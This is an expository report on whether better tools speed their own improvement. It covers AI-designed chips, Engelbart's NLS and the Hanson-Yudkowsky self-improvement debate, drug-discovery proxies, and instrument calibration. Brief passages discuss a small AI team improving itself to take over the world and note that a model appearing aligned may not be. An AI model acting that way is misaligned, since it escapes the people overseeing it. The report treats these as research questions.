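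The first Jalapeño chips ran several large language models in the laboratory, and a second version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory by August. Engineers may revise a chip that already works, so first-silicon success can mislead. Shan and colleagues think that measurements on the first chips probably helped OpenAI improve the second version's facilities for tracing what happens inside the chip.

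Architect Labs, a chip design company, has gone further in automating both design and checking. Two human architects wrote the specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood, and the company's AI system produced the complete circuit description, tests, formal proofs and supporting software in under two weeks. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the tests covered more than 95% of the design's code and functions, and that engineers found no faults when they loaded it onto an FPGA. The design runs language models on the FPGA, but no factory has yet made it as a dedicated chip. The company projects from the FPGA measurements that it will deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a comparable Nvidia product.

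Architect Labs can usually change the specification and have a new, checked design running within 48 hours. Whole-chip runs take longer because they must wait for the conventional design software to finish. An AI model running on Redwood also found improvements to Redwood's own timing and software, which makes the loop unusually short. Automating the checks could remove the twofold limit if the checks are reliable. But if the AI misreads the specification, it may write the same mistake into both the circuit and the tests, and high test coverage would not reveal it.

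## What happened when Engelbart's laboratory tried to bootstrap its own tools?

Chipmakers improve their design software to sell chips. But in the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, built computer tools first for his own group, so that each version would help the group make the next. He called this bootstrapping. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about why it had not gone further, and what that meant for AI.

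### The plan of 1962

Engelbart set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He wrote that people solve complex problems with four kinds of help: physical objects, language (including the concepts they think in), methods of working, and training in the other three. A person and these aids form a single system, so a better computer would achieve little unless the language, methods and training changed too. Engelbart thought that people's effectiveness was probably not limited by their intelligence. He saw no reason why better aids couldn't improve it as much as travel had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats.

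Engelbart proposed starting with computer programmers. A computer can easily process their working material, and anyone can test their results by running the program. The group would also do a lot of programming itself, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up the research. He called this the plan's "basic regenerative feature". Four to six people would build tools for the programming their own research required, and others would later adapt the tools for the outside world.

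Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he expected any worthwhile gain to be obvious without sophisticated measurement. He wrote that if no gain was obvious "after a year or so", the group should become more scientific.

### A laboratory that experimented on itself

The group's main product was NLS (On-Line System). In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968), Engelbart and William English described twelve screens sharing one computer. Users pointed at text with a mouse, which the group had invented and tested against a light pen and a joystick, and could give commands with the other hand on a five-key handset. They wrote documents as outlines. A reader could hide the lower levels, show only the first line of each paragraph, or jump to a passage by its name. The group aimed to do all its work in NLS, including plans, programs,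 reports and notes. It was well funded for its time, with one two-year contract from April 1968 worth $1,515,222 (Engelbart, English and Evans, *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques*, 1969).

Bootstrapping was most direct in the software that produced NLS. Programmers described the system's commands in a special language, and a translator turned the description into a working program. They had made the translator with Tree Meta, a program used only for making translators. A programmer could often change how a command behaved by editing the description in NLS and translating it again. The description also served as documentation.

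In *Advanced Intellect-Augmentation Techniques* (1970), a report by Engelbart and his staff, the software engineer Charles Irby shows how a programmer would add a command to swap two pieces of text. The programmer opens a guide file in NLS, follows its links to the code that handles commands, and uses the existing "move" command as a model. NLS records who last changed each statement and when, and the programmer can compile the new code without leaving the system. Irby also notes that programmers were still slowed down by a disk too small to keep all the files at hand, and by having to recompile and reload parts of NLS to test a change.

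On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, quote Irby's memory of the audience as "spellbound". The audience saw one system for writing, editing, scheduling and running programs, and most had never seen a mouse. The demonstration showed that a small group could build working tools years ahead of everyone else's. It could not show whether NLS had helped the group build them faster, because that would have required a comparison with a similar group working without it.

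### Did NLS speed up its own improvement?

By 1970 the laboratory had 25 full-time staff, and most of them used NLS every day. Engelbart reported "encouraging success" in moving the programmers on line. Their continued use of NLS is some evidence that it helped, since they knew how to work without it. But the group described its accounts of working on line as subjective. It had measured the computer's performance and simulated other equipment, yet still judged the progress of bootstrapping mostly by intuition. Engelbart blamed this on the effort of keeping the service running, which had also taken staff away from developing better working methods. Eight years earlier he had predicted obvious gains within about a year, but nobody seems to have timed the same programming job with and without NLS.

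A fair comparison would have been difficult, because the staff, the software and the equipment were all changing at once. Much of the improvement also came from outside. The group designed its own display controllers, but it leased the computer, bought the disk, and modified a time-sharing system from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1970 it was preparing to move to a larger commercial computer to serve more people. That computer would have been available even if Engelbart's staff had never used their own tools.

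NLS very probably made some changes to NLS quicker, so the loop gain was above zero. The surviving evidence doesn't show how far above.

### How the group came apart

In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was planning the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Engelbart volunteered to run its information centre. He hoped that people on the network would become the next group to use NLS and help improve it. Most of them wanted either a library or nothing from the centre. The laboratory's mail system never caught on elsewhere, because simpler mail programs were already available. Bardini and Friedewald quote a 1973 memo in which staff member Richard Watson admitted that the centre often had to see the network's needs in terms of NLS and so sometimes misjudged them. This is a weakness of bootstrapping itself, because people who test a tool on themselves learn only what they need,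 which may differ from what other users need.

At its peak the laboratory employed 50 people, according to the Computer History Museum. Several veterans, including English, left in 1970–71 for PARC, Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. In 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four groups that had to meet weekly to discuss their personal and working lives. They complained about unclear goals and about Engelbart's leadership. Some then took courses from Erhard Seminars Training, a self-help organisation, and a few gave up research and moved to communes. Bardini and Friedewald's account of this episode relies heavily on a lightly fictionalised book, although former staff confirmed the main points in interviews. ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, and SRI sold the project to Tymshare, a computer services company, in 1977.

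### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart on a blog in November 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and continues until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had any chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

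Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying this, though he never proposed to take over anything. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could improve one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team didn't become "radically productive", even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to improve itself and take over the world if UberTool could not.

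### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have pulled away from the rest of the world, because the tools didn't help with the hardest part of the work. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Writers would still have to come up with the arguments themselves, and no mouse or screen could improve their brains. Yudkowsky compared this to running a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on its own code. The compiler may become 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements. Tree Meta probably gave Engelbart's group a one-time gain of this kind.

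Most of the progress the group relied on also came from elsewhere. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a company produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. In another of his examples, a 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then 1%, which makes the group 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.67, times as productive. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the problem, the group goes from doing the equivalent of 0.1% of the world's work to 0.17%.

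Yudkowsky used *k* for what this report calls loop gain. He doubted that Engelbart could have raised it above 1 even by making his own chips and electricity. He argued that the outcome would be different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work. He imagined human researchers simulated on computers. A 50% faster computer would make all of them think 50% faster, including the ones designing the next computer.

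### What the record supports

Later events fit Hanson's explanation well. Researchers at PARC redesigned Engelbart's system to make it easier for beginners. They dropped the handset and used a mouse with an ordinary keyboard, a combination that made no sense to Engelbart. Bardini and Friedewald credit PARC, Apple, Microsoft, CERN and Netscape with bringing the ideas to the public after much trial and error. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes Engelbart's work, argues that the world still fell far short of what the 1962 plan made possible. Even so, people outside the laboratory found improvements that years of self-testing had not produced.

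The laboratory is a weaker test of whether a group can pull ahead of the rest of the world. UberTool would have kept its tools secret, while Engelbart planned from the start to share his, showed them to a thousand competitors, and lost some of his best people to one of them. Funding problems and quarrels also ended the work, so we can't tell how far the loop would have run. The laboratory's failure to pull ahead doesn't prove that the loop was weak, either. A loop gain of 0.9 would multiply a group's capacity tenfold in total, but a group that began with a thousandth of the world's capacity would still end up with only about a hundredth.

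Irby's description supports Yudkowsky. NLS helped programmers find, edit and compile code, but they had to decide for themselves what to build. If the mechanical tasks took 40% of their time, then by Amdahl's law NLS could not have sped up their work by more than a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however good it became. But the 40% is a guess, and so is Yudkowsky's figure of a tenfold overestimate. He acknowledged that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart.

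Engelbart and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what thinking consists of. Engelbart saw concepts and methods as part of how people think, so a better way of organising an argument could make someone a better inventor without any change to the brain. Yudkowsky attributed most invention to processes that people can't observe or adjust. The laboratory could have tested this by checking whether its staff had better ideas after years of using NLS, but it never did.

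Yudkowsky conceded that the mouse was adopted worldwide, as part of ordinary economic growth. Engineers now design chips with mice, screens and networks, so Engelbart's ideas helped produce better computers. This feedback occurred across the whole industry, and competitors benefited as much as anyone. If an alignment team's tools spread in this way, the team would work faster, but so would the people building the systems it was trying to make safe.

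### Tools that do some of the thinking

Yudkowsky's reply suggests an objection to using the history of instruments at all. Lathes, microscopes and sequencers relied on people to do the inventing, whereas a language model can propose an experiment, write the code and interpret the results. The objection is serious because if AI can speed up 90% of a project instead of 40%, the maximum overall speed-up rises from 1.7 times to 10 times. A better model may also be better at many of these tasks at once, which a better text editor never was.

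AI may also weaken Hanson's argument about small insights, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model as its own community of builders and users. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. PARC's designers improved on NLS partly because they wanted something different from it, and more copies of the same programmer might not have helped Engelbart much.

Other limits remain even when the tool can think. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart depended on companies such as Intel for hardware, and AI developers still depend on outside suppliers for chips and power. Engelbart also chose programming partly because anyone can see whether a program works. AI systems have the same advantage when they write code, but a model that appears aligned may not be. Researchers should therefore measure how much a thinking tool raises the loop gain. This is easier now than in 1970 because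 they can give the same task to an old model and a new one, and several groups have begun to publish such comparisons.

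## Why did better tools not make drug discovery cheaper?

Engelbart's group never measured how much its tools helped. Drug companies and their regulators kept better records. From 1950 to 2010, drug discovery tools improved enormously, but each new drug became far more expensive to develop.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes how drug discovery became more expensive even as its tools improved. DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year. High-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of compounds against a protein, had become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Yet the industry's research spending per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years.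 This trend is known as Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

A company usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and tests many compounds against it. It tries the best ones in cells and animals, then in three phases of human trials. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter Phase I win approval, and failures account for about 75% of the cost of a new drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. By Amdahl's law, cheaper screening could therefore save only a small part of the total. This bottleneck explains why costs didn't fall much, but not why they rose a hundredfold, or why drugs entering trials were more likely to fail than in the 1970s, when companies had far fewer compounds to choose from.

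The decline in new drugs per dollar ended around 2010, and OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* describes a modest rise since then. US approvals were 20 to 30 a year and have roughly doubled, with 46 in 2025 according to Charles River, a contract research company. But many of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 50,000 projects and found that failure rates in clinical trials had fallen in recent years but were still higher than in the 1990s.

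Costs have not clearly come back down. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at the largest companies at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return on their research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 therapies, the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%.

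### Scoring candidates on a proxy

Scannell and Bosley's explanation starts from the fact that companies can't test every compound in patients, so they choose among candidates using proxies, such as how tightly a compound binds to a protein or how well it protects a mouse. A proxy's predictive validity is the correlation between its ranking of candidates and their ranking on the real outcome.

In the model, each candidate has a true quality *R*, which is how well it would work in people, and a score *Y* on the proxy. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The company picks candidates that score above a cut-off *y*, and a candidate truly works if its quality is above a threshold *r*. The share of chosen candidates that truly work is

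P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

Testing more candidates helps because a company can then set a stricter cut-off. If it needs one candidate, it can take the best of 10,000 instead of the best of 1,000.

When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between the proxy and the real outcome by 0.1 often improves the chance of choosing a candidate that works more than testing ten times as many candidates does, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to work. A company that tests 10,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.4 has a 5% chance of choosing one that works. Raising the correlation to 0.5 doubles the chance to 10%. With the correlation still at 0.4, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get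 the same result.

A simpler calculation shows where the effect comes from. A candidate's true quality can be written as

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × ε,

where ε stands for everything the proxy misses and averages zero whatever the score. A candidate with score *Y* therefore has an expected quality of ρY. If a company tests *N* candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the expected quality of its choice is ρ times the expected maximum of *N* draws from the bell curve.

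| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Expected quality at ρ = 0.5 | Expected quality at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to about 0.59 has the same effect without testing more compounds. Expected quality rises in proportion to the correlation, but the top score grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *N*, so each further tenfold increase in *N* adds less than the one before. For a company already testing 100,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 improves expected quality about as much as testing 80 times as many candidates.

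The effect is much smaller when a large share of candidates pass. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, modelled a trial that 39% of candidates pass. Raising the trial's correlation with commercial and technical success from 0.1 to 0.2 made a drug that passed 18% more likely to be profitable, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 added only 1.5%. At a 39% pass rate, even a perfect trial can make success at most about 2.6 times as likely (1/0.39). The pass rate was the same at every correlation, so a company can't tell how good its trial is by counting how many drugs pass.

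Adding more tests is often a poor substitute for a better one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the real outcome finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they select work. A second test can even make the choice worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with the real outcome. Agreement between two tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

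These results are calculated from assumed correlations. Scannell and Bosley got broadly similar results when they replaced the bell curve with other distributions, but the model can't show what the correlations were in 1950 or 2010, so they relied on history for that.

### Domagk's mice

In the early 1930s the German researcher Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on mice infected with streptococcus bacteria. One dye did nothing to bacteria in a culture but protected the mice, because the body converts it into its active form. Chemists refined it into Prontosil, the first sulfa drug.

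By 1995 the industry had switched to screening compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found five promising leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens without finding a credible candidate. Scannell and colleagues think the main problem was that a compound can bind to an isolated protein but fail to get into a living bacterium, or be pumped straight out. Any compound that cured Domagk's mice could already get into living bacteria and stay there.

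Scannell and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that test results correlate with a compound's quality at 0.8 for the mice and 0.2 for the proteins. The best of 200 compounds tested in mice would then have an expected quality 2.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten million tested on proteins. But the two correlations are guesses, and the comparison isn't quite fair. GlaxoSmithKline wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and its collection of compounds was poorly suited to finding them. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found many such drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s with tests like Domagk's. That is a good argument for the older tests, though the easiest antibiotics may already have been found by 1995.

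Using live animals doesn't guarantee a good proxy either. A 2007 review of stroke research counted at least 883 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals. Doctors had tried 97 of them on patients, and only two clearly worked. Timing was part of the reason. In animal studies of tirilazad, one of the failed drugs, researchers typically gave the first dose 10 minutes after the stroke, compared with five hours in the human trials.

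### Why poor disease models stay in use

A disease model is a laboratory stand-in for a disease, such as an infected mouse or a culture of cancer cells. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best disease models fall out of use because they lead to cures. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Once those drugs were on the market, researchers had little reason to look for more and moved to diseases with worse models. A poor model doesn't lead to a cure, so the disease remains untreated and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better. The average predictive validity of the models in use could therefore fall even if no single model got worse.

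Cancer research fits this account. The US National Cancer Institute began routine screening in 1955 with two fast-growing mouse leukaemias, and later switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. The drugs found through these screens helped cure some fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most patients with advanced disease. Researchers had known since the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate predicts how well it responds to these drugs, but they kept using fast-growing cells, even after 2000, when the industry turned to drugs aimed at particular cancer genes.

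Habit and convenience also keep poor models in use. In Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell says that researchers mostly choose a model because their contractor offers it or their PhD supervisor used it. A review of 28 dossiers written for doctors running first human trials found that fewer than a third gave any reason for choosing the animal model.

Speeding up a screen with low predictive validity may do harm, because it mainly produces more candidates that look promising and then fail in expensive trials. Scannell and Singh (2025) argue in the first part of the same article, *The predictive validity crisis*, that some early AI drug companies made this mistake by choosing laboratory tests that suited machine learning but reflected human disease poorly.

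The hypothesis explains why productivity declined gradually and why it declined even as the tools improved. But nobody has measured the average predictive validity of disease models over time. Much of the case also comes from one researcher, Scannell, who co-wrote most of these papers and owns a consulting firm whose clients include companies that sell disease models.

### Rival explanations

Tougher regulation raised the cost of drug discovery, but it is only part of the explanation. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers could give a new compound to patients after very little testing, in ways that would now be considered unethical. Regulators have since asked for more evidence. In 2008, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration called for long-term heart-safety trials of every new diabetes drug. But *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that drugs fail most often in Phase II, mainly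 because they don't work well enough, and tougher safety rules don't explain that.

Regulation may also have lowered predictive validity. The best proxy for a patient is another patient, and stricter rules made researchers wait longer to test compounds in people. According to Scannell and Singh, researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. If they are right, some of the effect of regulation looks like poor drug selection in the records, so the two explanations can't be fully separated.

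Competition from existing drugs may be another cause. Scannell has called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. It is as if every new song had to be better than the whole Beatles catalogue, and the old records were nearly free. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about a tenth of what it was. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. The OECD essay describes competition from existing drugs as arguably the most important cause of the decline.

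The same model represents this cause as a higher threshold *r*. Suppose a company tests 10,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.5. If one candidate in 100 is good enough to sell, its top choice has about a 35% chance of success. If better existing drugs raise the standard to one in 1,000, the chance falls to 10%, even though the company's tools have not changed.

Many people in the industry say instead that the easy targets have been used up. Scannell and Bosley object that this underestimates how hard the early discoveries were. They add that the argument is often circular, because the only evidence that the remaining targets are hard is that research has become less productive. There is also no shortage of untried compounds or proteins. But their own hypothesis, that good disease models have run out, is a version of the same idea. It can also become circular if the only evidence that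 a model is poor is that drugs selected using it fail.

The two ideas differ on whether better models would restart progress. A better model should quickly lead to new drugs if the models are the bottleneck, but it would mostly let companies give up sooner if the remaining diseases are simply hard to treat with drugs.

### Choosing a better proxy

Hepatitis C is the best evidence that a proxy can be the bottleneck. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989, but for a decade they could not grow it reliably in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs. In 1999 a German group built a replicon, a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside cultured cells. It lacks the genes for the virus's outer structure but keeps the copying machinery that the drugs attack. Companies could then screen large numbers of compounds against something close enough to the real infection,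 and the resulting drugs cure most patients. Fast screening had been available for years, but it became useful against hepatitis C only once there was a good proxy.

Some companies have done well by choosing diseases with good proxies. In cystic fibrosis, a faulty gene disables a channel that carries chloride in and out of cells. Vertex looked for compounds that restored the channel in cells taken from patients. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so doctors could tell within days whether a drug was working, and a fall in sweat chloride predicted better long-term lung function. Regeneron likewise concentrates on diseases with strong genetic evidence. AstraZeneca reviews each project against five requirements, including the right target and the right patients.

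These examples come from Drug Target Review, which picked the companies because they had succeeded. Drug research is partly a lottery, as the OECD essay points out, so some successful companies will have been lucky. Vertex and Regeneron also found problems that suited the available proxies, but doing so doesn't produce a better proxy for Alzheimer's disease.

Drug projects are about twice as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports their target. The steep fall in sequencing prices after 2007 may therefore have helped drug discovery more by improving the choice of targets than by speeding up any step. The benefit has been greatest for rare diseases caused by a single gene, which helps explain why approvals rose after 2010 while the number of patients per drug fell. It is smaller for common diseases with many causes. Companies also crowd into the same few targets because they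 can all see the same genetic evidence.

Scannell and colleagues argue that companies invest less in better proxies than their value would justify because most of the benefit goes to others. A company can patent a compound, but once a trial shows that a new target works, competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the disease model that led to it. Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was profitable enough to cause a political controversy, but the replicons used as a disease model in its development are little known outside the field.

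Predictive validity is also very hard to measure. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of drugs whose effects in people are known. Companies run human trials only on compounds that scored well, so they never learn which of the rejected ones would have worked. Researchers can calibrate a new model on old drugs, but only for a disease that already has many successes and failures, and by then new drugs and better models are less urgently needed. A disease that nobody can treat has no successes to calibrate against. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty with the benchmarks they use as proxies for alignment.

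## How were tools checked when nothing better existed to check them against?

Drug companies eventually find out from patients which of their drugs work. This outcome is a ground truth, the real answer against which a measurement or prediction can be checked. Someone who builds an instrument more powerful than any other has no such answer to consult. If a new microscope shows lines that no older one shows, the lines may be in the specimen or the lenses may have produced them, and there is no better microscope yet to settle the matter. The naked eye can't settle it either, because it can't see anything so small and, as *Experience Generalized* (2025) points out, it is prone to illusions of its own.

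Toolmakers could check flatness without a better reference by testing three plates against one another. Few other quantities are as easy to check, so people had to find other methods for them.

### Thermometers that agreed with themselves

Thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0 and 100 but nowhere in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains why this was hard to resolve. People infer temperature from something they can see, such as the height of a mercury column, using a rule that links the two. To test that rule, they would already have to know the true temperature.

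In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by trying to produce known temperatures with mixtures of hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale. In that mixture the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But he had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's method could therefore identify the best thermometer only for people who already agreed on a theory of heat.

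The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tested thermometers without relying on a theory. He reasoned that if one type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. When an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air, read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer in ordinary glass read 354 and one in crystal read 360.5. Regnault also filled two air thermometers with air at different pressures, and up to 340 degrees their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

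This test assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so a failure is hard to dispute. A pass is weaker evidence, since all air thermometers could be wrong in the same way. NYU notes that Regnault never showed that air expands evenly as it warms. When he replaced the air in one thermometer with a sulphur gas, it read almost 3 degrees lower at about 320 degrees. If thermometers of the same type had agreed with each other but the two types had disagreed, the test would have given no reason to prefer either type.

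Regnault's air thermometer even contained a mercury thermometer, the type he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. An error in this measurement hardly changed the final reading, and mercury was reliable at the moderate temperatures there. A flawed instrument can help build a better one if its errors have little influence on the result.

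Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to make a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People trusted the earliest thermometers because the readings roughly matched the sense of touch. But lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, while a thermometer gives the same reading either way, so people came to trust the thermometer over the hand. After Regnault, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined temperature by the work an ideal engine could get from heat, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from an ideal one. If an air thermometer is off by 0.2 degrees and the thermometers used to estimate that error are 1% out, the correction is off by only 0.002 degrees. Each round leaves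 much less error than the one before, as with Maudslay's screws.

None of this is final proof. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses Chang's point that Regnault could always have varied something else, and he had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

### Butterfly scales, diatoms and ruled glass

Microscopists tested their lenses on specimens with very fine markings. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy* traces the idea of such test objects to astronomy. One of the first was a scale from the wing of a blue *Morpho* butterfly, which the physician C. R. Goring described in 1827. Walker recounts in *Exploring classic insect test objects for the optical microscope* how Goring viewed a scale through one lens while changing the width of its opening. A narrow opening showed only the lengthwise ridges, and the cross-lines appeared only when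 the lens was fully open. Goring had found by trial that resolution depends on the width of the cone of light the lens accepts, more than forty years before Abbe explained why. This test object helped people improve the microscope as well as rank lenses.

Natural objects made poor standards, however. By the middle of the century, the most popular were diatoms, single-celled algae with finely patterned glassy shells. Wallich, in *On the Markings of the Diatomaceae in common use as Test-objects*, complained that the spacing of their lines varied by about 5% to 50% within a species. An unscrupulous optician could make a mediocre lens look good by choosing a specimen with widely spaced lines. Abbott's *Nobert's Test Plate, Moller's Diatom Type Slide, and Modern Microscopes* lists one species as having anywhere from 34 to 80 lines in a thousandth of an inch.

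Nobody knew what the markings were, either. The leading authorities thought that one popular diatom was covered in hexagonal pits, and they cited a photograph as proof. Wallich, who thought the markings were diamond-shaped bumps, objected that a microscope's camera receives the same image as the eye, so it repeats any illusion created by the lenses or lighting. Microscopists could not settle such questions until they had an instrument that worked differently. Electron microscopes showed that the marks on a springtail's scales, another classic test, are real spines, according to the collector's page *Scale of Podura*. The beads that Victorian observers saw on silverfish scales were an optical effect, according to the same collector's *Scale of Lepisma Saccharina*.

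Wallich proposed replacing diatoms with the glass plates of Friedrich Nobert, a German instrument maker. Nobert used a machine to rule bands of parallel lines, each band finer than the last. His 19-band plate ranged from 11,240 lines per inch to 112,668 in the finest band, where the lines were about 225 nanometres apart. Nobert's machine settings determined the number of lines in each band, so people knew the correct count without looking through a microscope.

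J. J. Woodward, a US Army surgeon, was one of several microscopists who had reported seeing the lines in the finest bands. *Remarks on the nineteen-band Test-plate of Nobert*, his account of November 1868, describes counting the lines in photographs of the plate. The 17th band showed 30 lines in one photograph and 40 in another, but Nobert had ruled 51. The crisp lines in the last four bands were spurious. Woodward and his colleague Edward Curtis had noticed too few lines in an earlier photograph, but explained this away by assuming that the whole band was never in focus at once. Nobert saw the same photograph and thought Curtis had photographed the wrong bands. Two rival observers in Boston had not counted the lines because one of them thought it impossible.

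Once people counted the lines, they could use the plates to rank lenses fairly. Abbott reports that the English lenses he lists, which worked in air, failed beyond the 12th band, while Continental lenses with a drop of water between glass and specimen separated the lines up to the 15th. In 1869 Woodward became the first to resolve the 19th, according to Luminous-Lint's *Photomicroscopy of Joseph Janvier Woodward (1833-1884)*. His five counts averaged 110,820 lines per inch, 1.6% below Nobert's figure, a difference of less than one line in the whole band.

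The plates had a weakness at the limit of what microscopes could resolve, where users most needed them. If nobody can see the lines in a band, the lens may be too weak or the ruling may have failed. Woodward had to infer that the last four bands were sound from the correct line counts in the first fifteen. Nobert later ruled lines about 100 nanometres apart, well below Abbe's limit for light, and Antiques Trade Gazette's *Why a Nobert slide rules* reports that microscopes could not resolve these lines until 1966.

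### Weber's bars

Unlike Nobert, who could make lines of known spacing, physicists cannot make a gravitational wave strong enough to test a detector. Gravitational waves are ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. In the 1960s, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with large suspended aluminium bars that would vibrate when a wave passed. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) describes how he announced in 1969 that bars about 1,000 kilometres apart had responded together too often for it to be chance. The waves he reported were far stronger than theory allowed.

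Other groups built their own bars. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) lists four experiments that failed to confirm Weber's result. Tony Tyson of Bell Laboratories, for example, ran a more sensitive detector for three months without recording an event. But his bar responded to vibrations at 710 cycles per second and Weber's to 1,657, so his experiment didn't exactly repeat Weber's.

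The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists in 1972 and 1975, argued that such experiments could not settle the dispute by themselves. A good detector registers gravitational waves if there are any. To know whether a detector should have registered some, physicists must know whether detectable waves are reaching Earth, and for that they need a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. A physicist who believed in the waves could conclude that Tyson's detector was faulty, and one who didn't could conclude the same about Weber's. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* quotes Weber's suggestion that the bars might be more sensitive than theory implied, because a wave could release energy stored in the metal.

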